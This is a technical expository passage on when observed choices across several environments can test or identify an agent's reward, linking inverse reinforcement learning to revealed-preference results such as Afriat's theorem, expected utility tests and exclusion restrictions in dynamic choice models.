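For entropy-regularized agents, one environment leaves the reward open up to a choice of value function, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates. Rolland and colleagues use a second environment to remove this freedom. Let π₁ and π₂ be the agent's policies in the two environments, v₁ and v₂ its value functions, P₁ and P₂ the transition probabilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors. The formula for the reward from the second section must hold in both environments:

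r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′), and

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

The reward is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) = λ [log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)].

There is one such equation for each state and action, or |S||A| in all. The observer knows everything in them except the 2|S| values. Adding 1 to every reward raises v₁ by 1/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by 1/(1 − γ₂) in every state, and the equations still hold. At most 2|S| − 1 of the unknowns can therefore help to satisfy them, which means that the system has rank at most 2|S| − 1. At that rank, the number of restrictions is

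|S||A| − (2|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1.

This is the same number as for a state-only reward in one environment, when that system has full rank. With 10 states and 4 actions, the two policies must satisfy 21 restrictions, and each further environment adds 30 more. With two actions and two environments, there is exactly one restriction, however many states there are.

The heron on the river has two actions, so we can write out its one restriction in full. Suppose crossing always succeeds in the first environment but fails half the time in the second, when the river floods. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. Define the odds of crossing as the probability of crossing divided by the probability of staying. Eliminating the values from the four equations shows that the odds on the north bank times the odds on the south bank must be the same in both environments. If the south is worth more than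 the north, this raises the odds of crossing from the north and lowers the odds of crossing back by the same factor, so the product doesn't change.

Before the flood, the heron crossed from the north on 80% of days (odds of 4) and from the south on 10% (odds of 1/9). If its reward is action-dependent, the product of these odds, 4/9, must stay the same during the flood. If the heron then crosses from the north on two days in three (odds of 2), its odds from the south must be 2/9, or about 18% of days. If it still crosses from the south on 10% of days, no action-dependent reward fits. For this test to just distinguish 10% from 18% at the 5% significance level, an observer would need about 260 days on each bank in each environment.

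If the heron passes the test, we can also use the flood to work out its rewards. If we set the reward for staying in the north to 0, the others must be −5.46 for crossing south, 2.26 for staying in the south and 6.91 for crossing back.

Cao and colleagues had earlier proved a general result for environments they call value-distinguishing. Two environments are value-distinguishing if, when the right-hand side of the system above is set to zero, every solution includes at least one constant value function. A reward that fits both policies then "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". Rolland and colleagues show that two environments are value-distinguishing exactly when the system has rank 2|S| − 1, which is easier to check.

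Both papers are mainly about identification, so the possibility that no reward exists gets little attention. Rolland and colleagues' proof assumes that the two agents share a reward, which implies that the equations have a solution. Their algorithm finds the values by least squares, which returns an answer even when the equations contradict each other. It then calculates the reward from either environment's formula. The two formulas agree only if a common reward exists, so comparing their results would test whether there is one.

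In their experiments, such a test would impose many restrictions. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the system always had its maximum rank of 35. Since it has 90 equations, 55 restrictions remain. The condition also held for two grid environments with 100 squares and four directions of movement, which differed only in the amount of random drift. There the policies would have to satisfy 201 restrictions.

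### Environments that reveal less can test more

The number of equations is fixed, so lowering the rank by one leaves one more aspect of the reward undetermined but adds one restriction. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the rank is between 10 and 19, so the number of restrictions is between 21 and 30.

At the lowest rank, the agent must behave identically in both environments. For exact maximizers, *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that two environments with the same discount factor have the same optimal actions for every action-dependent reward if and only if their values satisfy V₂ = LV₁. Here L is an invertible matrix whose rows each sum to 1, and it must be the same for every policy and reward. When such a matrix exists, entropy-regularized agents also choose identically in the two environments.

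Such environments needn't look alike. In the flood, staying always works but half of all attempts to cross fail. Suppose that in a windy year crossing always works, but when the heron tries to stay, the wind carries it to the other bank 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two environments are equivalent in Batra's sense. For example, suppose staying in the south earns 1, crossing from the north earns −c, and the other two rewards are 0. In both environments, the heron should leave the north if c is below 4.5 and stay there if c is above 4.5. If it crosses from the north in the flood but stays there in the wind, any action-dependent reward that fits both choices must make the two actions equally good on the north bank.

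A reward that also depends on the next state could explain this change in behavior, because all four transition distributions differ between the flood and the wind. Batra proves more generally that if any transition probabilities differ at a state with at least two actions, some reward of this kind has different optimal actions in the two environments.

Equivalent environments are rare. Consider an environment with 10 states and 4 actions in which every transition has positive probability. The possible environments near it form a 360-dimensional space, and Batra's result implies that the equivalent ones form only a 90-dimensional set within it. An arbitrary change to the transition probabilities will almost never produce an equivalent environment, but an experimenter can deliberately construct one.

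### Parts of the state that the agent can't influence

Sometimes the reward can't be identified from choices, however many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environments with an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If the weather is such a variable, an extra reward on every sunny day doesn't affect the agent's choices, even if sunny days are more common in the next environment.

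Besides the constant solution, the proof constructs a second solution to the equations with zeros on the right-hand side. It corresponds to raising the reward only when the exogenous variable has a particular value. This second solution lowers the rank by at least one, which adds at least one restriction.

The effect was large in a standard model of corporate investment that Rolland and colleagues tested. In the model, a firm with 20 possible levels of capital and 20 of productivity chooses among 20 rates of investment, and its productivity is exogenous. The two environments differed in how much productivity fluctuated. The system of 8,000 equations had rank 552 instead of the maximum of 799. The values are therefore undetermined in 248 directions instead of one, but there are also 7,448 restrictions instead of 7,201.

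Choices in two environments can predict behavior in a third even when they don't identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition under which every reward that fits the first two environments implies the same policy in the third. The investment model met this condition for a third environment with much larger fluctuations, so an observer could predict the firm's entire policy there and compare it with what the firm did. However, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that predicting behavior in every possible environment requires knowing an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

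### Choosing environments to learn a reward

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can choose the environment for each demonstration. The learner first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the experiments, this method learned an equally good reward with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

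An observer who doubts that a common reward exists should often choose environments that have little left to reveal about it. Villin and colleagues prove that, after enough demonstrations, the estimated reward must lead to nearly optimal behavior in such environments. The proof assumes that the demonstrator has a single reward and maximizes it, with a known weight on randomness. So if the demonstrator behaves unexpectedly in one of them, one of these assumptions is probably wrong. In an environment that has much to reveal, the learner could instead explain unexpected behavior by revising its estimate of the reward.

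Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the reward and picks environments and feedback to convey it. Each demonstration, comparison or correction adds one or more linear inequalities, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form the feasible region. A smaller volume means the reward is known more precisely. A volume of zero can mean either that the inequalities have identified the reward up to scale or that, as in the fork example, they contradict each other and leave only ties. Larian and colleagues don't need to distinguish these cases, because their teacher has a true reward that satisfies every inequality.

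Real agents make mistakes, so an observer may want to allow for some. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) allow for mistakes by several demonstrators in one environment. Each demonstrator has a limit ε on how far its value may fall short of the best possible, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit under that reward. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set, which is never empty because it always contains a constant reward. Kim and colleagues also assume that the limits don't exclude any of the rewards they want to recover, so they don't test whether the demonstrators share a reward.

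We can make the same kind of allowance across environments. In the fork example, the advantages of the chosen channels in years 1 and 2, plus twice the advantage in year 3, add up to zero under every action-dependent reward. So if the herons may lose up to ε each year, going right in year 1 can be at most 3ε better than going left. If ε is small, the only rewards that fit are ones under which these choices hardly matter.

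### Does the reward stay fixed?

If the reward may change with the environment, all these restrictions disappear, because the policy in each environment can then have its own reward. Cao and colleagues motivate the assumption of a fixed reward with an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when the government changes its policies, so rules estimated under old policies can't predict behavior under new ones. To make such predictions, economists need something that stays the same, and they usually look for it in preferences. This argument explains why stable rewards would be useful, but it doesn't show that rewards are stable.

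A change in the environment can easily change the reward too. A flood that makes half of all crossings fail probably also makes each attempt more tiring, which would change the reward for trying to cross. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics lab could cheaply vary the mass or friction of the objects that a human operator moves. A heavier object may take more effort to push, so an operator who dislikes effort would have a different reward for the same action. The observer could correct for this if they knew how much the reward had changed. Otherwise, a failed test might only show that the agent's work had become harder.

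The demonstrations may also come from different agents. Rolland and colleagues describe two experts who share a reward, but herons in two valleys may have different preferences. They suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes over time, which they think suits economics and finance, where conditions constantly change. Using one expert removes differences between agents, but that expert's preferences could change during the observation period.

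The agent must also notice that the environment has changed. Suppose that in year 2 the herons at the fork didn't know about the landslide and went right because they still expected to reach B. Their first two choices then reveal the same preference, and the reward that explained years 1 and 3, with a small bonus for the left channel and a much better lake B, explains all three years. An observer can reduce this problem by waiting until the agent has had time to learn where its actions lead.

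Returning the agent to the first environment at the end provides a further check. If it behaves differently there than it did at the start, something other than the transition probabilities has changed, such as its reward or its beliefs. If it behaves the same way, a lasting change in its preferences becomes less likely, but its reward may still depend on the environment. For example, a heron that finds crossing more tiring in a flood would return to its old habits when the water went down.

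## How do these tests compare with Afriat's theorem?

New prices change a shopper's options, just as a flooded river changes a heron's. In both cases, an observer can ask whether one fixed set of preferences explains the choices before and after the change. Sydney Afriat answered this question for shoppers in 1967. His theorem resembles the tests in the previous sections, but it restricts the utility function far less than the Markov assumption restricts a reward. It also assumes that more is better, which adds very little when applied to rewards.

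### Prices, bundles and cycles

The data are a list of purchases. On occasion t, the prices are p_t and the shopper buys the bundle x_t. The bundle costs p_t·x_t, the sum of price times quantity over all goods. A utility function rationalizes the list if, on every occasion, no bundle that cost the same or less has a higher utility than the one the shopper bought.

Economists call x_t revealed preferred to another bundle y if y cost no more than x_t on occasion t, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less, because the shopper could then have bought y and spent the change on a little more of everything. GARP rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict preference.

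Suppose a shopper buys only bread and fish. When a loaf costs 1 and a fish costs 2, the shopper buys 1 loaf and 2 fish. When a loaf costs 2 and a fish costs 1, the shopper buys 2 loaves and 1 fish. Each purchase costs 5, and the other bundle would have cost only 4. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The violation remains even if the shop sells only whole loaves and whole fish, because the 1 left over after buying the other bundle would have bought another unit of the cheaper good.

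If the shopper instead buys 2 loaves and 1 fish when bread is cheap, and 1 loaf and 2 fish when fish is cheap, each purchase costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5. Neither purchase reveals a preference between the bundles, so the list satisfies GARP.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* states Afriat's theorem as the equivalence of four claims about a list of purchases:

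1. Some preference ordering rationalizes the list, and under it every bundle has a better one nearby.
2. The list satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of every good rationalizes the list.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the same mixture of their utilities. Surprisingly, the first claim implies the fourth, which means that whenever some utility of the first kind fits the purchases, a concave one fits too. So no finite list of purchases can show that the shopper's utility is not concave.

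### Why the theorem holds

The conditions in the third claim are called Afriat's inequalities. We can read u_t as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t as the utility of a little extra money on that occasion. A bundle that would have cost 1 less than x_t must then be worse by at least λ_t. For the shopper who buys more of whatever is expensive, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

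Once we have numbers that satisfy the inequalities, we can write down a utility function:

U(x) = the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) over all occasions t.

Any bundle the shopper could afford on occasion t has utility at most u_t, and Afriat's inequalities guarantee that x_t has utility exactly u_t. For the shopper who buys more of the cheaper good, we can set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1. The utility of b loaves and f fish is then 4 less than the smaller of b + 2f and 2b + f.

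The hard step is getting from GARP to the numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* gives a short argument for lists in which no other bundle would have cost exactly as much as the one bought. At least one bundle must be strictly revealed preferred to none of the others, because otherwise the strict preferences would form a cycle, which GARP rules out. We set this bundle aside and solve the inequalities for the rest. We then add it back with a u low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above. Every other bundle cost more at the prices at which this one was bought, so a large enough λ satisfies the remaining inequalities. Adding bundles one at a time in this way covers the whole list. Ties in cost take more work, and *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives two short proofs of the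 full result.

An observer can look for forbidden cycles or solve the inequalities by linear programming. With 50 purchases, the linear program has 100 unknowns and about 2,500 inequalities.

### From baskets to occupancy measures

The pieces of the consumer's problem have counterparts in a Markov decision process:

| Shopper | Agent |
|---|---|
| Good | State-action pair |
| Bundle | Occupancy measure |
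| Budget set | All occupancy measures that are possible in an environment |
| Utility of a bundle | Expected discounted reward |
| Change in prices | Change in transition probabilities |

The heron that crosses the river and settles in the south chooses a bundle of 1 crossing and 9 discounted days of staying in the south. It could have had 10 discounted days of staying in the north.

A single purchase always satisfies GARP, much as an action-dependent reward can always explain a stationary, deterministic policy in one environment. Economists can usually observe purchases under several budgets, because prices change on their own and experimenters can set them. Observing an agent in only one environment is like observing purchases under only one budget.

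With a state-only reward, one budget can force a tie, because staying on a bank and crossing from it now count as the same good. The heron that crosses every day gets 5.26 discounted days in the north and 4.74 in the south. It would get the same bundle on average if it chose at random on the first day between staying in the north forever, with probability 47%, and crossing once to settle in the south. Its bundle is a weighted average of the bundles from those two plans, so a state-only reward can make it optimal only if the two plans are equally good.

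A second environment gives a second budget, but that budget often doesn't contain the bundle chosen in the first environment. When half of all crossings fail, a heron that keeps trying until it reaches the south makes 1.82 discounted attempts and then gets 8.18 discounted days there. It cannot get this bundle when crossing always works, and it cannot get the earlier bundle of 1 crossing and 9 days when half of all crossings fail. So neither choice reveals a preference between the two bundles. A shopper's bundle, by contrast, has a cost at any prices, so the observer can always check whether the shopper could have afforded it.

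A search for cycles would therefore miss most contradictions between environments, including the one at the fork with shifting channels. The choices there rank the four possible trips without a cycle, but they can't all be strictly optimal under an action-dependent reward, because a trip's value under such a reward is the sum of one number for the channel and another for the lake.

### Linear utility

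A linear test is much stricter than GARP, as the shopper who buys both goods at both sets of prices shows. Suppose each loaf is worth a and each fish is worth b, however many the shopper already has. When fish cost twice as much as bread, the shopper buys some of each only if b = 2a. When bread costs twice as much as fish, buying both requires a = 2b. Both equations hold only if a and b are zero. Yet this shopper satisfies GARP, and buying more of the cheaper good is sensible.

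A mixed basket can be strictly better than anything else the shopper can afford if utility is suitably concave, but if utility is linear, it can at best tie with the baskets it lies between. Linearity is also why no reward makes it strictly optimal to mix two actions in the same state.

In economics, the test most similar to the reward test is the test of expected utility, in which a person chooses between lotteries. If we divide the heron's occupancy measure by its total of 10, the entries add up to 1, and crossing and settling becomes a lottery with a 10% chance of "north, cross" and a 90% chance of "south, stay". So choosing a policy means choosing a lottery whose prizes are state-action pairs, and the reward is the utility of each prize.

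Peter Fishburn found the exact condition for finite lists of such choices in 1975. In the version given in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis* (Payró, 2019), some expected utility function makes every choice strictly best exactly when no mixture of the chosen lotteries equals the mixture of the rejected ones with the same weights. Weights that break this condition form a contradiction certificate. At the fork, weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on the three years break it, because both the chosen and the rejected trips then use each channel half the time and end at A three quarters of the time.

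Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, explain why recorded choices can pass a check of the familiar axioms of expected utility and still contradict the theory. The independence axiom says that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery should not reverse the preference. The two choices recorded in the Allais paradox contradict expected utility, but neither can be obtained from the other by mixing in a third lottery. The axiom links each of them to a choice between two simpler lotteries, which the observer never saw. Checking the axiom on the recorded choices alone would therefore find no violation.

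Lim and Strzalecki strengthen the axiom so that every contradiction violates it, but checking the stronger version requires comparing many choices at once, in every possible arrangement. They conclude that it is easier to check directly whether a utility function exists, which linear programming can do quickly.

Clark (1988), in *Revealed Independence and Quasi-linear Choice*, describes a case in which ruling out contradictions between pairs of choices also rules out longer cycles. The chooser must respect mixtures of budgets, so that someone who picks x from one budget and y from another picks the halfway mixture of x and y from the halfway mixture of the budgets. The observer must also see choices from every mixture of the budgets. An observer with three years of data on herons has far less evidence and still needs Fishburn's condition.

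#### Choosing the questions

An experimenter can also choose questions for which no answers would violate expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes in each lottery are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one every possible set of answers fits some expected utility function. Each question includes prizes that appear in no other question, so the differences between lotteries cannot cancel out, as a violation would require. The large dataset choices13k, which records choices between lotteries, uses random draws of this kind. According to Lim and Strzalecki, none of the 4,741 people they examined in it could have violated expected utility, whatever they answered.

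An observer who moved an agent to entirely new states each time would have the same problem. Observing the agent in enough environments with the same states and actions avoids this problem, because their occupancy measures are all defined over the same prizes.

The Allais choices can also test expected utility when choices include random errors. Lim and Strzalecki point out that people who follow expected utility but make such errors can look as if they violate it. To avoid this confusion, they use two questions in which the chosen and rejected lotteries differ by exactly the same amounts, as in the fourth section's Allais example. If only the lakes matter, an entropy-regularized heron must choose the option with the higher chance of lake B equally often in both questions. A difference that persists over many trials is therefore evidence against both entropy-regularized and exact maximization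 of a reward that depends only on the lakes.

### Why "more is better" does not help

Afriat's theorem rules out a constant utility by assuming that more is better. Tests of expected utility usually can't do this, so Payró and Lim and Strzalecki require each chosen option to be strictly better than the rejected one.

Rewards need that stricter standard too. Every occupancy measure adds up to the same total, 10 for the heron, so no policy can give the agent more of everything. A constant positive reward therefore meets Afriat's assumption and still makes every policy optimal. Similarly, if every shop charged 1 for every good and every shopper had to spend exactly 10, a utility that counted items would explain any purchase.

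Agents also differ from shoppers in having no equivalent of leftover change. When a shopper passes over a cheaper bundle, an observer can infer a strict preference for the chosen one, because the shopper could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on something better. An observer who sees the heron choose one occupancy measure can conclude only that the others are no better, which is why the forced ties in the earlier sections arise.

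Shoppers can be in the same position when goods come only in whole units. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* gives an example in which a shopper buys one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when the prices are 2 and 3. Buying the more expensive good both times violates GARP. But a utility that counts units explains both purchases, because the 1 saved by choosing the cheaper good would have bought nothing. This explanation fails if the shopper could have spent the change on another good that comes in any quantity, even one the observer doesn't see. The taxi fare in the fourth section had a similar effect. The traveler would rather have kept the money, so going around in a circle was a contradiction rather than a tie.

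An observer who knows which prizes are better can use a stricter test than Fishburn's. *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis* (Border, 1992) studied whether a person's choices fit expected utility. As Payró describes the result, the lotteries pay money and the utility must rise with the amount. If no such utility fits, some mixture of the rejected lotteries stochastically dominates the same mixture of the chosen ones, meaning it gives a better chance of getting at least any given amount.

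Suppose that lake A has the most fish and lake C the fewest. A heron chooses B over a storm that takes it to A or C with equal probability. In another choice, it rejects B for a storm that takes it to A with probability 40% and to C with probability 60%. These choices fit a heron that likes C best, but not one that prefers more fish, because an equal mixture of the chosen options leads to A 20% of the time and to C 30% of the time, while the same mixture of the rejected options leads to each 25% of the time.

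Knowing the direction of preference can make a large difference to a test. When Lim and Strzalecki required utility to rise with money in the choices13k dataset, 2,035 people had faced questions on which they could fail the test, and 414 of them failed.

### Budgets with other shapes

Each good in Afriat's theorem has a single price, so the edge of the budget is straight. Bulk discounts and quotas bend it. Forges and Minelli's *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* extends the theorem to many such budgets by replacing the difference in cost, p_t·(x − x_t), with a function g_t(x) that is zero on the edge of the budget and negative inside it. GARP and Afriat's inequalities keep the same form, and the resulting utility still rises with every good. But it may no longer be concave, so choices can now rule out a concave utility.

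Choices across environments can contradict concavity too. Suppose the herons at the fork could have tossed a coin in years 1 and 2. In either year, the coin toss would have given the same occupancy measure on average, with half of the trips through each channel and half to each lake. In year 1 this was a mixture of going left to A and going right to B, so under a concave utility it must be at least as good as the worse of those two, which was going left to A. In year 2 the herons chose going right to A over the same mixture, but in year 3 they showed that they preferred going left to A. So if the choices were strict, no concave utility on occupancy measures fits them, although a non-concave utility does.

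If an observer applies the extended theorem directly to occupancy measures, by pretending that the agent can throw away some of its time, every agent passes. An agent can violate GARP only if it chooses an occupancy measure in one environment that lies strictly inside the budget of another, with room for a little more of everything. This can't happen, because every occupancy measure the agent chooses adds up to 10, and no environment with the same discount factor allows a larger total. An observer who wants a test that agents can fail has to require strict optimality, restrict the reward to a linear function, or both.

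### Agents that choose what to learn

So far, the agent has known the state and the options. Caplin and Dean (2015) test whether an agent that is uncertain about the state, and can give up some utility to learn more about it, does so sensibly. The observer knows the true state on each trial, how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the utility of each outcome, but not what the agent saw or how much utility it gave up to learn.

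The test has two parts. The first, "no improving action switches", requires that no other action would have done better on average across all the trials on which the agent took a given action. The second, "no improving attention cycles", requires that the agent could not raise its total utility across several decision problems by exchanging the ways it allocates attention among them.

For example, suppose a fish is equally likely to be in the left or the right pool, and a heron must guess which. A right guess is worth 1 fish in a poor season and 10 in a rich one. The heron guesses right 90% of the time in the poor season but only 60% of the time in the rich one, so its averages for the two seasons add up to 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 fish. If it had swapped the two seasons' guessing habits, the total would have been 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. Because the swap would have left the total cost of attention unchanged,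 no cost of attention, whatever its form, can explain the heron's behavior.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the second condition amounts to Afriat's inequalities with every λ_t equal. If λ_t may differ, the heron passes, because a fish could matter at least ten times as much to it in the poor season. GARP allows λ_t to differ because a unit of money may be worth a different amount of utility on each occasion. Caplin and Dean's test doesn't, and neither does a test for a Markov reward, whose values must stay the same in every environment. Caplin and Dean's test is still looser than one that requires everything to be linear, because it lets the cost of attention be any function of how the agent allocates attention.

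If the observer doesn't know the utilities, the familiar trivial explanation works again, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes and loses no utility by paying attention passes both parts of the test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* suggests ruling this out by requiring every inequality to hold by some margin.

### Radars and searchers

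That monograph is the latest in a line of work by the engineer Vikram Krishnamurthy, who presents revealed preference as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) started by asking whether we can tell from the signals of an enemy radar tracking us that it is "cognitive", which they define as maximizing some utility within a budget.

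They treat the radar as a shopper. In one version, the observer controls several drones, and the radar divides its time among them. The price of time on a drone depends on how precisely the radar can already predict the drone's movements. The observer can change these prices by making the drones fly more or less erratically, and the radar's budget is a limit on average precision. After several rounds, the observer checks whether the prices and time allocations satisfy GARP. With two drones, a radar that reacted to prices like the shopper in the first example would fail this test.

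These radars don't solve a Markov decision process. They make one choice per round, and that choice doesn't affect the next round's prices, which the observer sets. The radars follow moving targets within a round, but this only helps to determine the budget. The utility is a function of one round's allocation and may be nonlinear, while a Markov reward adds up over time, and the agent has to account for how each action changes its later options.

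According to the monograph, the approach generalizes classical inverse reinforcement learning in three ways. It tests whether a utility exists before estimating one, lets the observer probe the agent, and allows choices from a continuous range. All three differ from the usual practice of inverse reinforcement learning, but its mathematics can also do the first, since Ng and Russell's inequalities can show that only trivial rewards fit. "Replaces" would also be a better word than "generalizes", because the radar test leaves out the effect of today's action on tomorrow's options.

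Some agents in the monograph do plan ahead. One kind repeatedly observes a hidden state, incurs a penalty for each observation, and decides when to stop and act. This is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent must act on beliefs about a state it can't see. The monograph shows that Caplin and Dean's test applies here too, with the whole stopping rule treated as a single way of paying attention and the total penalty for the observations as its penalty. This works because the agent's observations don't change the hidden state. But the observer sees only the true state and the final action, so they can't test any particular decision to keep looking.

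The monograph's test for an agent that searches for a hidden object comes closest to a test for a Markov reward. The observer knows how many times, on average, the agent looks in each place before it finds the object. These averages are an undiscounted occupancy measure, and the total cost of the search is linear in them. The cost of looking in each place may change from season to season, while the chance of overlooking the object stays the same. In the previous section, the transitions changed and the reward stayed fixed. Here the transitions stay fixed, so every way of searching is available in every season and the observer can compare them directly.

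Suppose a heron looks on average 3 times in the reeds and 2 times in the shallows in one season, but 2 times in the reeds and once in the shallows in another. However much effort each look took in the first season, the second season's method would have taken less in total, so the heron fails the test. It would have passed if it had used the first method in both seasons, because the test compares its searches only with one another.

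## Which assumptions have made dynamic choice models testable in economics?

An action-dependent reward can explain so much behavior in a single environment that economists who observe only one environment need further assumptions to make their models testable. They may assume that some variable doesn't affect the current reward, that the reward is concave, or that today's tastes don't depend on the future. The behavior that each assumption rules out depends on what else the economists know, above all the discount factor.

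### A variable that matters only later

A state-only reward is an assumption of the first kind, because it makes the current reward the same for every action. Abbring and Daljord study a much weaker version, which they call an exclusion restriction. In its most common form, one action gives the same current reward in two particular states but leads to different prospects. If the agent takes that action more often in one state than in the other, only the different prospects can explain why, so the size of the difference shows how much the agent cares about the future.

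The simplest case is a problem that the economist John Rust made famous. Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses and had to decide when to replace their engines. Suppose that an engine's mileage is low, medium or high and that running the bus for a year raises it by one level, up to high. A replaced engine has low mileage the next year. As in the second section's economic model, Zurcher also responds to random shocks that only he sees, and we set the reward for replacing an engine to 0. Abbring and Daljord's condition then takes four steps:

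1. Let R be the value of replacing the engine, leaving out the shock. It is the same at every mileage, because a new engine always costs the same and always resets the mileage to low.
2. Being free to choose is worth m(x) more than having to replace the engine, where m(x) is minus the logarithm of the share of engines Zurcher replaces at mileage x. So a bus with mileage x′ next year will be worth R + m(x′).
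3. Running the bus this year is worth r(x) + γ(R + m(x′)). The log odds of running it rather than replacing the engine equal this value minus R.
4. Assume that running the bus costs the same at low and medium mileage, so r(low) = r(medium). When we subtract the log odds at medium mileage from those at low mileage, r and R cancel:

log odds(low) − log odds(medium) = γ [m(medium) − m(high)].

The discount factor is the only unknown left. Suppose Zurcher replaces 20% of engines at medium mileage and 50% at high mileage. The bracket is then 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92, and the share he replaces at low mileage determines γ:

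| Share replaced at low mileage | Difference in log odds | Implied discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.885 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.54 | −0.59 |

A discount factor must be at least 0 and below 1, so the model can explain only shares above 9.1% and up to 20%. Without the exclusion restriction, it could explain any share strictly between 0 and 100%.

Behavior can pass the test even when the restriction is false. Suppose running costs rise with mileage, so that r is 0.26 lower at medium mileage than at low. A manager with a discount factor of 0.6 would then behave exactly like the one in the second row, and an observer who ignored the rising costs would overestimate the manager's patience. Abbring and Daljord themselves call the assumption of equal running costs questionable for buses.

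It is more plausible in some of their other examples, such as an American drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25% of additional costs until their total for the year reached $2,510, and then the full price. The same prescription presumably does a patient as much good whether the total so far is $1,000 or $2,400, so a patient who cuts back at $2,400 is probably thinking ahead to the higher price.

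### The reward for the other action

Setting the reward for replacement to 0 at every mileage rules out no behavior by itself, but it helps determine which behavior the model rules out once we add an exclusion restriction.

Suppose, for example, that the heron on the river gets a reward of 0 for staying on either bank and the same reward for crossing from either bank. The two banks are then equivalent for the heron, so it must cross equally often from each. Abbring and Daljord point out that with two states and two actions, such a model can't explain any behavior that depends on the state. It therefore rules out the heron in the second section, which crosses from the north on 80% of days and from the south on 10%.

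If the reward for staying can differ between the banks, the heron's behavior can be explained even when crossing gives the same reward from both. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 0 for staying in the north, 1.61 for staying in the south and 0.40 for crossing fit it exactly. In general, if the rewards for the reference action are free, requiring another action to have equal rewards in two states excludes no behavior. In the second section's formula, raising v in one of the two states always raises the action's reward there relative to its reward in the other state, so we can adjust v until the two rewards match.

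A failed test therefore counts jointly against the exclusion restriction and the assumed rewards for the reference action. Attributing the failure to the exclusion restriction requires knowing those rewards.

### No solution, one or several

Replacing an engine erases the effects of earlier choices, which is why the condition for buses is linear in γ and has at most one solution. (If Zurcher replaced engines equally often at every mileage, both sides would be zero and any discount factor would fit.) In most problems, the effects of a choice last longer. If K is the reference action, k the other action, and x₁ and x₂ the two states in which k gives the same reward, the general condition is

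log odds(x₁) − log odds(x₂) = γ [P_k(x₁) − P_K(x₁) − P_k(x₂) + P_K(x₂)] (m + γP_K m + γ²P_K² m + …).

P_k(x) lists the probabilities of the next states after action k in state x, and P_K is the full matrix of these probabilities for the reference action. In the last bracket, the first term covers the next period, and the later terms cover the periods after that if the agent keeps taking the reference action. The later terms may offset the first.

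As γ rises, the right-hand side can then increase and later decrease. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, it rises to about 0.07 at a discount factor near 0.75 and then falls. The observed difference in log odds is 0.04, so discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The same choices could come from an agent who cares little about a large difference in prospects or one who cares a lot about a small difference.

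In that example, the agent takes action k on 49% of its visits to the second state. If we change this to 48% and keep everything else the same, no discount factor fits. The observed difference in log odds doubles to 0.08, while the largest difference the model can produce falls to about 0.044. An observer would need nearly 10,000 visits to tell 48% from 49%, so in practice the conclusion could easily be wrong.

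Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many discount factors can fit if we leave out those very close to 1. If the effect of today's choice disappears after the agent has taken the reference action ρ times, at most ρ discount factors fit.

A second exclusion restriction makes the test much stricter. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer has 30 independent choice probabilities. Setting the reference action's rewards to 0 leaves 31 unknowns, which are 30 rewards and the discount factor. One exclusion restriction leaves 30 unknowns for 30 probabilities, so it can only limit the range of behavior that fits. A second leaves 29 unknowns, and almost all behavior fails the test.

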